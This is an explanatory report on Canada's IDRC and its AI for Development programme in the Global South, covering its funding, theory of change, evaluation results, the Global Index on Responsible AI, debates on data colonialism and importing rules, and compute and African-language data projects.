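# IDRC's theory of change for AI in the Global South and the debates around it

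## How does IDRC expect research funding to change who writes AI rules?

The International Development Research Centre (IDRC) is a Canadian Crown corporation, a state-owned body that works at some distance from ministers. It funds research in the Global South, a loose political term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which IDRC uses interchangeably with "low- and middle-income countries". Since 2020, its Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) programme has paid universities, policy institutes and innovators in those countries to study AI, build applications with it and advise governments on it. IDRC expects that having their own AI researchers will let these countries write their own AI rules, which they would otherwise probably borrow from elsewhere.

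Canada's parliament created IDRC by statute in 1970. The Government of Canada's *International Development Research Centre Act*, consolidated in 1985, tasks it with helping developing regions build up "the research capabilities, the innovative skills and the institutions" that they need to solve their problems. Research capacity in this sense includes both trained people and the universities and institutes where they work. According to IDRC's own account of its early years, reproduced by the STEPS Centre, a British research group, local researchers carried out the projects and non-Canadians held nearly half the seats on the board. IDRC is still accountable to Ottawa, since its chair reports to Parliament through the minister of international development, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's profile, *International Development Research Centre*.

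### From AI4D Africa to the partnership with Britain

IDRC and Sweden's aid agency, Sida, launched the first phase, AI4D Africa, in 2020 with CAD20 million. IDRC's programme page, *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, gives its length as five years, but IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* gives it as four. The money supported three policy research hubs (one working in French, two in English), three university laboratories and nearly 100 local innovations. In a 2021 call, AI4D offered public universities CAD1 million per laboratory over three years. According to Sweden's aid register, Openaid, researchers are the main beneficiaries, and poor people are expected to benefit later from what the researchers develop.

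The second phase brought in a much larger funder, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which now provides about five-sixths of the money. The two partners announced the phase in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the first annual review of the phase, it formally began on 15 April 2024 and will end on 31 March 2029. The gap between the announcement and the formal start explains most of the confusion over launch dates. AI4D counts from the 2023 announcement, while IDRC dates the partnership to 2024 but labels the new phase "2025–2029" so that it follows the Swedish one.

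Published totals for this phase range from CAD70 million to CAD130 million, mostly because they count different things. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) and IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) both give the highest figure, CAD130 million (£80 million), which is the combined pledge of a wider group of funders that included the Gates Foundation. The joint programme of IDRC and FCDO made up a little over half of that, nearly CAD70 million, of which IDRC contributed CAD11.2 million. In June 2024 the two funders extended the programme to the Indo-Pacific and added CAD34.7 million from Britain and CAD6.9 million from IDRC, according to IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*. This brought the programme to about CAD111 million, which IDRC has rounded to CAD100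 million in some places and CAD110 million in others.

FCDO puts the programme's total funding at £63.6 million, of which £53 million is British. This is the safest single figure because it comes from a review of the programme rather than an announcement. *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (UK government, 2026) puts the British contribution at £58 million, the sum of two pledges of £38 million and £20 million, and neither document explains the £5 million difference. In September 2026, the digital-aid commentator Vota still gave the total as £63.6 million in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (2026). That year, FCDO cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% compared with 2024/25.

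In its 2023 announcement, IDRC described responsible AI, the programme's central term, as ethical, inclusive and sustainable. Once the British partnership was running, IDRC spoke instead of AI that is safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable. The AI4D home page combines the two lists.

### The argument of 2018

This reasoning goes back to an April 2018 white paper by Matthew Smith, a senior programme specialist at IDRC, and Sujaya Neupane, a postdoctoral brain scientist at MIT. *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018) carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily IDRC's, but AI4D lists it as the first milestone in its own history. Britain's aid ministry of the time paid part of the cost, so British interest predates the 2023 partnership.

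Smith and Neupane argue that AI makes many activities cheap to carry out at scale, including harmful ones, because it runs on infrastructure that already exists, such as the internet and large datasets. Whether a society ends up with better diagnosis or better surveillance depends on its institutions. Following the World Bank, they argue that the benefits of digital technology are shared fairly only where "analogue" foundations (regulation, skills, institutions) are in place, and they judge these largely absent in many Southern countries. Governments there often have little capacity to protect privacy. Low tax revenues limit what they can do for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and the officials responsible for regulating AI understand little about how it works.

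They also describe an "AI divide" between those who can design and deploy AI applications and those who cannot. The first group also decides which applications get built and for whom. As evidence of a divide between countries, they cite an estimate by the consultancy PwC that 70% of AI's global economic impact would go to China and North America. The divide also exists within countries, by gender, race and class.

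Smith and Neupane predict that introducing a powerful technology into weak institutions, with a narrow group in charge of its design, will lead to rising inequality, economic disruption, social unrest and, in some countries, political instability. They expect this if the world continues "blindly forward", and they extrapolate from earlier enthusiasms in development work, from computers and mobile phones to blockchain. They call current thinking on AI's social effects speculative and report that hardly any empirical research exists to guide AI in poorer countries. They also concede in an endnote that their position inside a Northern funding institution heavily influenced their view.

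Their most important warning for AI4D is about regulation. Lessons from the North are useful, they write, but it is "critical not to directly import institutional and regulatory approaches" into places where institutions and culture differ. They give little evidence for this, considering how important the warning later became. They describe no imported AI law that failed, which is unsurprising for 2018. Their closest examples are technical ones. A system trained on North American data may give inappropriate results elsewhere, and a self-driving car tested on well-marked roads would likely do badly on others. It is plausible that laws transfer as poorly as trained models, but this is only an analogy. Four years later, Smith and Seward (2022) made the point more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence and Development*. They wrote that relying on imported strategies and regulations greatly raises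 the chance of applications that conflict with local values and damage trust, but they also gave no example of an imported approach that had failed.

Smith and Neupane call for action in three areas:

- In policy and regulation, they want regular surveys of AI use and AI rules in the South, and research into which regulatory models suit states with little institutional capacity.
- In applications, they want support for tools that serve social ends, tests for bias, and studies of who gains and who loses.
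- In infrastructure and skills, they want open data and computing resources, AI expertise inside government, and "centres of excellence" in Southern countries.

Researchers in the South should lead and conduct the work. The centres would do research and advise governments on policy and regulation, and a global "AI for Development fund" could pay for them. AI4D, with its university laboratories and policy hubs, looks very much like the start of that fund.

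The executive summary lists four risks: bias and unaccountable decisions; surveillance and loss of privacy; loss of jobs and tax revenue through automation; and the undermining of democracy and political self-determination. The body of the paper describes its risks as "short- to medium-term" and also discusses cyber crime, so it does cover deliberate misuse of AI. It does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people might become unable to direct or stop an AI system. The closest it comes is an endnote that quotes a 2016 expert report dismissing AI as an imminent threat to humankind, followed by a joke about a video game whose computer-run characters built super weapons and hunted the players. In 2022, Smith and Seward likewise placed general, humanlike AI outside the scope of AI in development "at the time of writing".

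### From grants to rules

A theory of change is a funder's explicit account of how its spending should lead to a result, including the assumptions each step needs. AI4D's current version, in FCDO's April 2025 review, has six outputs that should lead to two outcomes, responsible AI policies and the spread of useful AI applications. Outputs are what a programme produces, such as a paper or a meeting with a minister. Outcomes are the changes those outputs should cause, such as a better law.

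IDRC's route to policy starts with grants to two kinds of institution, and grantees keep their own views. At the time of the review, twelve university laboratories in eleven African countries were training students and doing research. Their main purpose is to build skills, though governments also ask them for advice. Policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa work directly with governments in their regions. An advocacy firm, Niyel, leads the hub in Senegal, which suggests that IDRC does not expect research papers to reach ministers on their own.

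Labs and hubs should then produce local evidence on how AI affects an economy or a society and which forms of governance would suit it. The programme then helps researchers present this evidence to policymakers through events, publications and research in which officials take part. With better evidence, officials should write better rules, which should limit the harms of AI and spread its benefits more widely. FCDO measures whether rules improve by counting the countries whose scores rise on the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country ranking that IDRC also supports.

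AI4D controls the early steps in this chain, and governments control the later ones. During the first year, the programme's managers reclassified one indicator, the number of new policies and regulations "informed by AI4D evidence", from an outcome to an output. AI4D now counts a policy that draws on a grantee's work as something it produced, although a government wrote the policy and might have written much the same one without the grant.

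IDRC expects a parallel chain of effects for AI applications. Grants pay for datasets, skills and small projects, which produce tools for health, farming or education. Tools with proven results then receive help to grow, so more people benefit. The only scaled innovation in the programme's baseline came from Jacaranda Health, whose PROMPTS platform uses AI to triage messages. The laboratories support both chains, as Smith and Neupane's centres of excellence would have done.

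### What the policy chain takes for granted

FCDO lists ten assumptions under the theory, and the policy chain depends most on three of them. One is that leadership by Southern organisations produces better results. For that to be true, local researchers must know relevant things that outsiders would miss, such as which duties a small regulator could enforce, and they must be free to choose their research questions accordingly. The review's evidence for this assumption concerns AI tools rather than laws. HealthAI, an organisation working with IDRC's health network, studied the needs of the network's researchers and innovators and found that top-down AI tools often fail to address local priorities. The finding is credible, but it comes from people who build the local alternative.

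Southern leadership would lose its advantage if donors set the agenda through their calls for proposals, or if the leadership came only from a few urban institutions as remote from farmers and informal workers as foreign consultants are. The AI divide that Smith and Neupane describe exists within countries. FCDO recognises a related risk, that a sudden increase in funding could overwhelm a small number of African institutions. IDRC is exploring using intermediary organisations with more capacity to take on the funds, which would ease the strain but add another layer between funder and researcher.

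FCDO also assumes international interest in Southern perspectives, research and evidence. Southern research can shape national laws without that interest, but not global standards, and AI4D aims to influence both. In 2023 the UK government set the goal of making five or more African countries globally influential in the conversation on AI and helping at least ten to create sound regulatory frameworks. The theory requires the states and companies that draft international rules to change a text because of Southern evidence, which is much harder to achieve than an invitation to a summit. If the leading AI powers settle matters among themselves, or welcome Southern delegates but leave their drafts unchanged, this part of the theory fails, and a programme that counts events and engagements may be slow to detect the failure.

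The biggest assumption is that policies informed by contextual evidence will lead to a more responsible and inclusive AI ecosystem. For that to happen, a government must want the evidence, turn it into a rule and enforce the rule, including against foreign companies whose systems its citizens use. FCDO's list covers demand, on the grounds that AI's continued relevance should make governments and funders want more research, but it omits enactment and enforcement. The omission is odd because the 2018 white paper treated weak institutions as central to the problem and recommended building AI expertise in every branch of government, including regulators. Officials do take part in AI4D's research and events, but none of the six outputs is a regulator's ability to apply a rule.

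A capable government could also break the chain. Smith and Neupane reported that authoritarian regimes in low- and middle-income countries had already invested in powerful surveillance technologies and used them against dissidents. If such a regime drafted a law on facial recognition, the law would be locally written and well adapted to local conditions, but it would still be a bad law. AI4D wants rules that both protect rights and reflect local perspectives, and FCDO gives no guidance for cases where these aims conflict. Local authorship is therefore most valuable where researchers are free to oppose their government as well as advise it, but the ten assumptions do not include that freedom.

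### What has changed since 2018

Naser Faruqui, IDRC's director of education and science, restated the case in *Three ways Canada can contribute to the global development of artificial intelligence*, written after the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. He starts from agentic AI, meaning systems that set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks with minimal human intervention. These systems are very different from the crop-disease classifiers in the white paper, but the dangers he names are nearly the same: deeper inequality, concentrated power and weaker rights, above all for vulnerable communities. He does not raise loss of control, although IDRC now funds an African hub on AI safety. He asks for stronger evidence on what works, for whom and under what conditions, almost word for word what Smith and Neupane requested eight years earlier. He also concedes that examples of impact at scale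 remain limited.

The bigger change is in the reasons given for Canada to fund this research. Smith and Neupane appealed to fairness and the risk of instability in the South. Faruqui adds foreign policy, trade and security, arguing that Canada, as a middle power in an increasingly transactional world, would gain a wider network of strong AI partners. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when Canada and Sweden supported nine African universities in using AI for disease surveillance. He writes that the South African team helped detect the Omicron variant and informed Canada's own public-health response. IDRC's founding Act already refers to cooperation between richer and poorer regions "for their mutual benefit", but the appeal to self-interest is now far more explicit and the goal is wider. IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025), on that year's G7 summit, presents the adoption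 of responsible AI beyond a handful of nations as essential for global prosperity and stability.

Adopting AI and writing the rules for it are different aims. A country can adopt AI quickly under rules it copied from abroad, and a country that writes its own rules may restrict products its partners hope to sell. Faruqui treats the two aims as compatible. In his account, Canada's economic and security interests advance as countries shape AI to fit their own priorities. He does not discuss what IDRC should do when a grantee's advice to its government conflicts with one of those interests.

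## Has funded research given Southern countries more say over AI rules?

IDRC-funded researchers have helped several African governments draft AI strategies. It is much less clear what those strategies would have contained without their help, or whether evidence from the South has changed any international text on AI.

### The first-year results

In its April 2025 review, FCDO gave AI4D an A+ overall and an A++ for helping researchers get their evidence used in policy. The A++ is based on six indicators, all for the year to March 2025.

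| Policy indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of policymakers taking part in research | 20 | 66 |
| Publications aimed at policymakers | 9 | 13 |
| Engagements with senior policymakers | 22 | 22 |
| Events supported | 10 | 27 |
| Instances of African institutions sought out for expertise | 20 | 67 |
| New policies or regulations informed by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |

According to FCDO, grantees helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa that year, as well as the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. Some also helped put strategies into practice in Senegal, Benin and Ghana. FCDO does not name the other four of the eleven policies in the count. Part of the credit belongs to the Swedish-funded phase, when the policy hubs built the government relationships they still use.

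The African Union strategy covers the most countries, and FCDO describes several grantees as directly involved in drafting it and its implementation plan. However, AI4D also gives multi-year support to the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, which has run roundtables and assessed countries' needs. When AI4D supports both an agency and the researchers it consults, the consultation is weaker evidence of demand than a request from a government that AI4D does not support.

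Most of the six figures measure activity. The first indicator counts instances rather than people, so an official who joins three workshops may be counted three times. The 67 cases in which institutions were sought out for expertise include citations by policymakers, who can cite a paper without acting on it.

The targets are also a poor guide. Results more than tripled the target on two indicators and matched it exactly on two others. Elsewhere in the review, FCDO reports exact matches for people trained in gender, disability and inclusion (85), beneficiaries reached (1,100) and extra funding raised (£950,000). Managers may have set some milestones late, when they could already see the results. FCDO does not explain the pattern, but it recommends more realistic milestones.

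FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review, and a colleague from their team checked its quality, so the officials were assessing work they were responsible for. They used the first year to establish baselines, so they set no targets for outcomes. They also reclassified two indicators as outputs, one on new policies and one on institutions sought out for expertise, reasoning that AI4D's money had contributed strongly to both. Both then counted towards the A++.

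Genesis Analytics, an outside firm, evaluated the first phase for IDRC in 2024 to help design the second. In FCDO's summary, the evaluators credited AI4D with investing early in African AI and championing its ethical use. FCDO also says that AI4D-supported experts played a significant role in drafting national and continental strategies, but does not explain how anyone established this. The criticisms are more specific, namely that AI4D needed to connect its partners better with each other, with governments and with companies, and that it communicated its impact poorly. IDRC responded with grants to coordinate the policy hubs and laboratories. No later assessment seems to have appeared. In an article on budgets set in March 2026, ICTworks, a website on technology in aid work, still treated the A+ review as the latest one published.

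### The Global Index as a yardstick

With those two indicators gone, AI4D's only measure of policy outcomes is the Global Index on Responsible AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on 38 indicators. Seventeen cover government policy on matters such as children's rights, impact assessments and public procurement, five cover civil society, and 15 cover background conditions such as the rule of law. The remaining indicator lowers a country's score if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. A local expert in each of 135 countries collected the evidence.

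IDRC and FCDO fund the Index through AI4D (AI4D, *Global Index on Responsible AI*), so the programme pays for the measure it uses to judge itself. In the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (July 2026) state that the views in it are not necessarily those of the funders and that the Index team made the final decisions on method.

A bigger concern is that one grantee both supports efforts to improve African AI policy and grades the results. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Index and runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which AI4D pays to coordinate its policy hubs. The grades do not look inflated, since Africa came last of all regions, with an average of 22 out of 100 against 35 worldwide.

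The Index also fits AI4D's purpose imperfectly. Its indicators derive from international agreements, chiefly UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. They measure whether a rule exists and is binding, whether officials consulted outsiders, and whether anyone has implemented it. They do not measure whether local researchers shaped the text, so a country could raise its score by copying a foreign law.

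The Global Center on AI Governance's press release *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the average Southern country had policies on 2.5 of the Index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. The Northern average rose from 8.2 to 11.1, so the South grew faster in proportion but the absolute gap widened. Most of the Southern growth consists of unenforceable strategies and guidelines. In the South, 78% of cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. There is evidence of implementation for 45% of the Southern cases. *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), from the Moroccan news site Le360, reported that fully binding rules cover less than 5% of the indicators assessed in Africa.

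FCDO expects to report rising scores in its 2026/27 review, but the method has changed. The 2024 edition had three dimensions, which Aix-Marseille University's *Global Index on Responsible AI* lists as human rights, governance and capabilities. The new edition has five and examines implementation more closely. A country's score could therefore rise or fall without any change in its policies.

Timing is a further problem in Asia. The evidence for the second edition ends in September 2025, but AI4D launched its Asian policy observatory only in February 2026. The Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia leads the three-year project with three partners across South and Southeast Asia (Perera, 2026, *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development*). The project will spend its first year on mapping and benchmarking, then engage with governments on policy in the second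 and third. If FCDO counts Asian countries whose scores rose between the two editions, it will include changes that predate the observatory. LIRNEasia and one of its partners, the East-West Management Institute, also help to compile the Index, so in Asia too, organisations due to advise governments also help to grade them.

Even a real improvement might have happened without AI4D. Governments everywhere are writing AI strategies, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the fastest growth among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. The African results do not show whether AI4D made a difference. Six African countries score above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Grantees helped draft the strategies of three of them, but they also helped Senegal, Uganda and South Africa, which are not among the six. Egypt and Morocco scored above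 average without an AI4D policy hub or laboratory. A fair test would compare countries where AI4D operates with similar ones where it does not, and account for the likelihood that AI4D chose places where universities and ministries were already interested.

### One laboratory, from grant to strategy

FCDO describes the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Ghana in more detail than any other example. AI4D dates the lab's launch to the first phase, so its first grant was probably on the terms of the 2021 call for university laboratories. The lab trains doctoral students, builds datasets and develops devices for disabled people. It has also worked on a framework for responsible AI, in projects involving Google and the French embassy. The researcher in charge of the grant then contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy.

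FCDO reports each of these steps, but its evidence of causation stops at the last one. It does not report what the principal investigator proposed, which passages resulted, or whether officials used the lab's research rather than the investigator's general knowledge. The government might also have invited the investigator without the grant, since it would probably consult professors at a large public university of science and technology when writing an AI strategy.

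The lab also has other funders, so it would be hard to credit a future change in Ghanaian policy to AI4D alone. The French embassy has given the lab €1.03 million, and FCDO's office in Ghana separately pays for it to deepen its policy work. FCDO reasonably presents the French grant as a sign that others value AI4D's partners.

Helping to draft a strategy also doesn't change a rule by itself. A strategy sets out what a government intends to do, and citizens gain enforceable rights only if a law or regulation follows. Grantees helped draft the strategies of Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, but the Global Center on AI Governance names all three among African countries with documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI. Ghana is included even though its score of 38 on the Index is slightly above the world average.

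Better evidence would not be hard to collect. An evaluator could compare drafts from before and after the lab's contribution and ask the officials who wrote them where each change came from. FCDO mentions plans for "outcome harvesting", a method that starts from an observed change and works backwards to its causes. But FCDO says the exercise will gather lessons and success stories, which would leave out cases where a ministry ignored the lab's advice.

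### Seats in global forums

Having a say in international rules can mean three things. A country is present if it has a seat or signs a declaration. It has influence if a text changes because of its arguments or evidence. It has power to decide if the text cannot pass, or cannot work, without its consent.

Southern countries are most widely represented at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, according to the timeline in the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. The panel has 40 experts from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity, and every member state can join the Dialogue. Neither body can bind a government. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that much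 now depends on who succeeds António Guterres as Secretary-General.

Participation in the AI summits has also widened. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) counts 61 countries that backed the Paris declaration in 2025 and 88 signatories in New Delhi a year later. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris. Their refusal shows that taking part in summits brings limited influence, because even a widely signed declaration does little to constrain the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models.

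The G7 has no Southern member, although its hosts invite guests. AI4D appeared at the 2024 G7 summit in Puglia through its group of funders, who joined an announcement there. Southern members have real decision-making power in the G20, which includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. The group works by consensus, so each member can block wording, though the texts are not legally binding. This power is also insecure, because the United States, which chairs the group in 2026, said in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa.

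Grantees have been active around these meetings. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists more than 70 speaking engagements, 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts, and contributions to the G20 and to a UN disarmament institute's AI initiative. The center planned to launch the Index on the sidelines of the UN Dialogue and helped launch a Southern network on trustworthy AI on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. Under the heading of global recognition and influence, the report says that more than 30 publications cited the Index, including some from the OECD and the governments of Australia and New Zealand.

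These are respectable results for a team of 13, but they show only that the Index has a presence. A citation shows that somebody found it useful, not that it changed a rule. The East-West Management Institute's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* credits the first edition with informing AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, but this is a partner's own claim, and "informed" can mean anything from a minor reference to a new legal provision. FCDO likewise describes contributions to global policy, but all the strategies it names as drafted with grantees' help are African. The clearest route from funded research to an agreed text is therefore through the African Union, where African governments already have the power to decide.

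None of FCDO's indicators measures progress towards the UK government's 2023 goal of making African countries globally influential on AI. The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network may be a more direct way to gain that influence, because governments that agree on a position beforehand have a better chance of changing a draft than researchers who speak at a side event. The network, for which the Global Center provides the secretariat, brings together officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. They held a closed-door meeting at the New Delhi summit and produced a discussion document.

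But they may not agree on much. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai says the South is unlikely to form an organised third pole in AI governance soon, because its members differ in their capabilities, their technological dependence and the regulation they want. It predicts looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages. If that is right, funders would do better to support coalitions on single issues than to seek a common Southern position.

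### The case for importing rules

All this work assumes that writing one's own rules is worth the effort, but there is a serious case for borrowing them instead. A government that adapts the European Union's AI Act gets definitions and risk categories that others have spent years negotiating, and it can later borrow the guidance and court rulings. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, so a matching law at home spares local exporters a second set of requirements and gives investors the familiar rules they like.

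Importing rules can give a small country more leverage over foreign suppliers. A supplier may leave a small market rather than build a special version of its product, but it has less reason to resist duties that it already meets in the EU. In his foreword to the second edition of the Index, Vilas Dhar, head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributes about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition to the EU Act alone. Shared rules can evidently spread binding protections faster than many separate national efforts.

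Dhar himself concludes instead that Southern countries lack bargaining power because they depend on technology they cannot yet replace. He rejects the view that they merely need help to catch up and harmonise with a global standard. He argues that a system in which a few governments set standards while others carry the burden of compliance would be unjust. The European example supports him on one point, since EU member states helped write the Act that binds them, whereas an African country that copies it has no vote on amendments.

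The argument that AI rules should fit local context is strongest where countries have different problems. Dhar praises Uruguay for giving platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them. Languages also differ, and a law written for European markets would not necessarily protect speakers of Wolof or Twi. The Global Center on AI Governance found that few governments require developers to use diverse datasets or adapt their systems to local contexts. Weak regulators are a less decisive reason for a country to write its own rules. A country without enough specialists will struggle to enforce any long and technical law, whether it is the EU's Act or its own, which is a reason for simpler rules regardless of who writes them.

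Local authorship does not guarantee the public a say either. Only 36 of the 135 countries in the Index have working mechanisms for civil society to take part in AI governance. A survey of 3,095 South Africans by the Global Center on AI Governance and its partners found that about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means.

A sensible government would probably borrow some rules and write others itself. It could borrow rules on product safety, because a faulty medical system is dangerous in much the same way everywhere, and write its own on public services, labour and language. Local researchers would then be most useful in deciding which foreign provisions to keep, change or drop. That work is still at an early stage. IDRC's *AI and digital governance*, which describes a CAD134,000 project to collect Southern research on the subject, calls the evidence available to African policymakers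 limited.

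## Can foreign-funded research reduce dependence on foreign AI?

A country can write its own AI rules and still run its hospitals, banks and schools on systems that foreign companies own. Critics often call this dependence colonial. AI4D's grants can reduce it for data and small, specialised models, but they can do much less about chips and the most capable AI. The grants also make researchers depend on donors.

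### The data colonialism thesis

Data colonialism is the thesis that extracting data from people's lives continues the colonial appropriation of resources in a new form. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set it out in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and developed it in *Data Grab* (2024). They argue that colonial powers treated land and labour as free for the taking and built an economic order on them, and that technology companies now do the same with daily life. In their account, these companies describe data as a raw material, collect it on terms that users cannot negotiate, and profit from what it reveals. Couldry and Mejias base the comparison on the dispossession of people and accept that colonialism's methods were different. Their thesis applies to users in Toronto as well as Nairobi, and to Chinese as well as American companies.

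The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made a related argument in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She argues that colonial states relied on political force, whereas companies now offer to solve social problems, for example by lending to people without bank accounts. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map where people live across the continent. In her view, systems built on Western assumptions fit African societies badly and crowd out local alternatives. She also criticises African start-ups, some of which speak of people's data as something to mine.

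In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams argues that AI is widening global inequality along colonial lines. She examines not only data but also the minerals in the hardware and the low-paid workers who label training data. Adams heads the Global Center on AI Governance, the IDRC grantee behind the Global Index, so IDRC supports the work of a prominent critic of the AI industry, though she does not speak for IDRC in her book. Couldry, Mejias and Birhane do not appear to have received IDRC funding for their work on this subject.

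One objection to Couldry and Mejias's analogy is that it understates colonial violence. Colonial rule killed and enslaved people, and accepting an app's terms of service is not comparable. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had already warned in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) against applying the language of decolonisation to causes other than the return of Indigenous land and life. Couldry and Mejias can answer that they compare functions, not suffering. But a concept that also covers a Canadian's fitness tracker explains little about Kenya's particular position.

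The analogy can also hide the role of domestic states and firms. Kenya's dominant mobile-money service, M-Pesa, belongs to Safaricom, a Kenyan company in which both the Kenyan state and the Vodafone group have long held large stakes. Southern governments also carried out the surveillance of dissidents that the 2018 white paper described. Birhane's criticism of start-ups partly anticipates this objection, but governments can still easily use a story about foreign extraction to excuse their own conduct.

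Users gain something too. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty, though other researchers dispute the figure. Payal Arora's *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) criticises Western pessimism about technology and describes young people in the South who are hopeful about it. These gains are a good reason not to treat every data-collecting service as theft, but they do not show that the terms are fair, since a user can benefit from a deal that gives the company nearly all the value. The thesis is most convincing as a claim about bargaining power, which a country has more of when it has alternatives.

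### What AI4D pays for

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to control the data, computing power, models and rules that its use of AI depends on. AI4D funds work on all four, but unevenly. Its policy hubs and observatories work on rules, and it has separate projects for data and computing power. The models it supports are small and built for particular tasks. For example, a team in Ghana trained one on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats, and it classifies the insects with 92% success, according to FCDO. No foreign company can withdraw a model like that, but it does not replace a general-purpose assistant.

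The main compute project will build a shared cluster of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, at the University of Cape Town. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* puts the budget at CAD8.4 million over three years. According to the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), the cluster should open within a year of the March announcement. The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the end of the third year. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare jobs offline and collect the results later.

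The university hopes to turn African researchers into creators of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. The budget, roughly US$6 million, is far too small for that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost more than US$100 million. The cluster is much better suited to adapting existing models and training small ones.

It could also create a divide within Africa, between the host and everyone else. At the African Compute Initiative's inception workshop, the statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy pointed out that fairness might mean either equal shares of the machine or equal waiting times (University of Cape Town, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*). IDRC and FCDO are funding research into how to allocate access.

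Canada added a little more when it chaired the G7 in 2025. G7 leaders promised in their statement on AI to work with developing countries to close digital divides (G7, 2025), and IDRC announced CAD1.5 million for compute. *AI Grants for the Global South*, from the funding website Granted AI, gives the same sum for IDRC's investment in the EQUAL Compute Network, so this is probably the same money, although IDRC's G7 announcement does not name the network. The sum is less than a fifth of the Cape Town budget. IDRC also promised research on AI that needs little computing power, which may matter more than the hardware this sum can buy.

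The largest data project is the African languages hub run by Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers in language technology. FCDO values its joint investment with the Gates Foundation at £8 million. Cheney (2025), in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*, reported that a group of donors including both had pledged a similar sum, US$10 million. A Gates Foundation official told her that covering about 40 languages would cost US$50 million over four years. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the hub was inviting proposals for 50 languages and its backers included Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

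Africa needs AI that handles local language better. Cheney cites an IDRC-commissioned study that found over 2,500 times more English data online than data in all African languages combined. She also describes a South African team building an HIV chatbot for girls and women, who found that large language models did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease.

It is hard to tell from AI4D's dataset figures whether it is meeting this need. In the year to March 2025, grantees produced six datasets against a target of three, and users downloaded AI4D datasets 513 times against a target of 400. Three of the six were on health, and the only one on language recorded Ghanaian accents in English. All the counted downloads were of datasets from the KNUST laboratory in Ghana. FCDO does not report who downloaded them, so the count does not distinguish Ghanaian students from foreign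 companies, which is the distinction that matters most if the worry is extraction.

### Who gains from a Dholuo dataset?

DhoNam is a collection of recorded speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work, and the people who helped create the recordings also helped decide how to share them.

Suppose they had released DhoNam under a standard open licence such as CC0, which gives up all rights. A Kenyan student could build a speech recogniser without asking permission or paying. A large foreign company could do the same, and with more chips, engineers and money, it would probably start selling a product first. Dholuo speakers might then pay for a service that their voices helped to create, while local start-ups found the market taken. Keeping the recordings private would prevent this, but then the student couldn't use them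 either.

Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that identical licence terms are unfair when users have unequal means. To address this, they and other researchers developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024. Anyone may use the data if they credit its creators and share any adapted version under the same licence. Users in countries the World Bank defines as high-income must also give something back. The dataset's owners decide what, such as money, computing power or a share in the work. DhoNam was the first dataset to use NOODL and was still the only one in April 2026, according to Tarkowski (2026) in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*.

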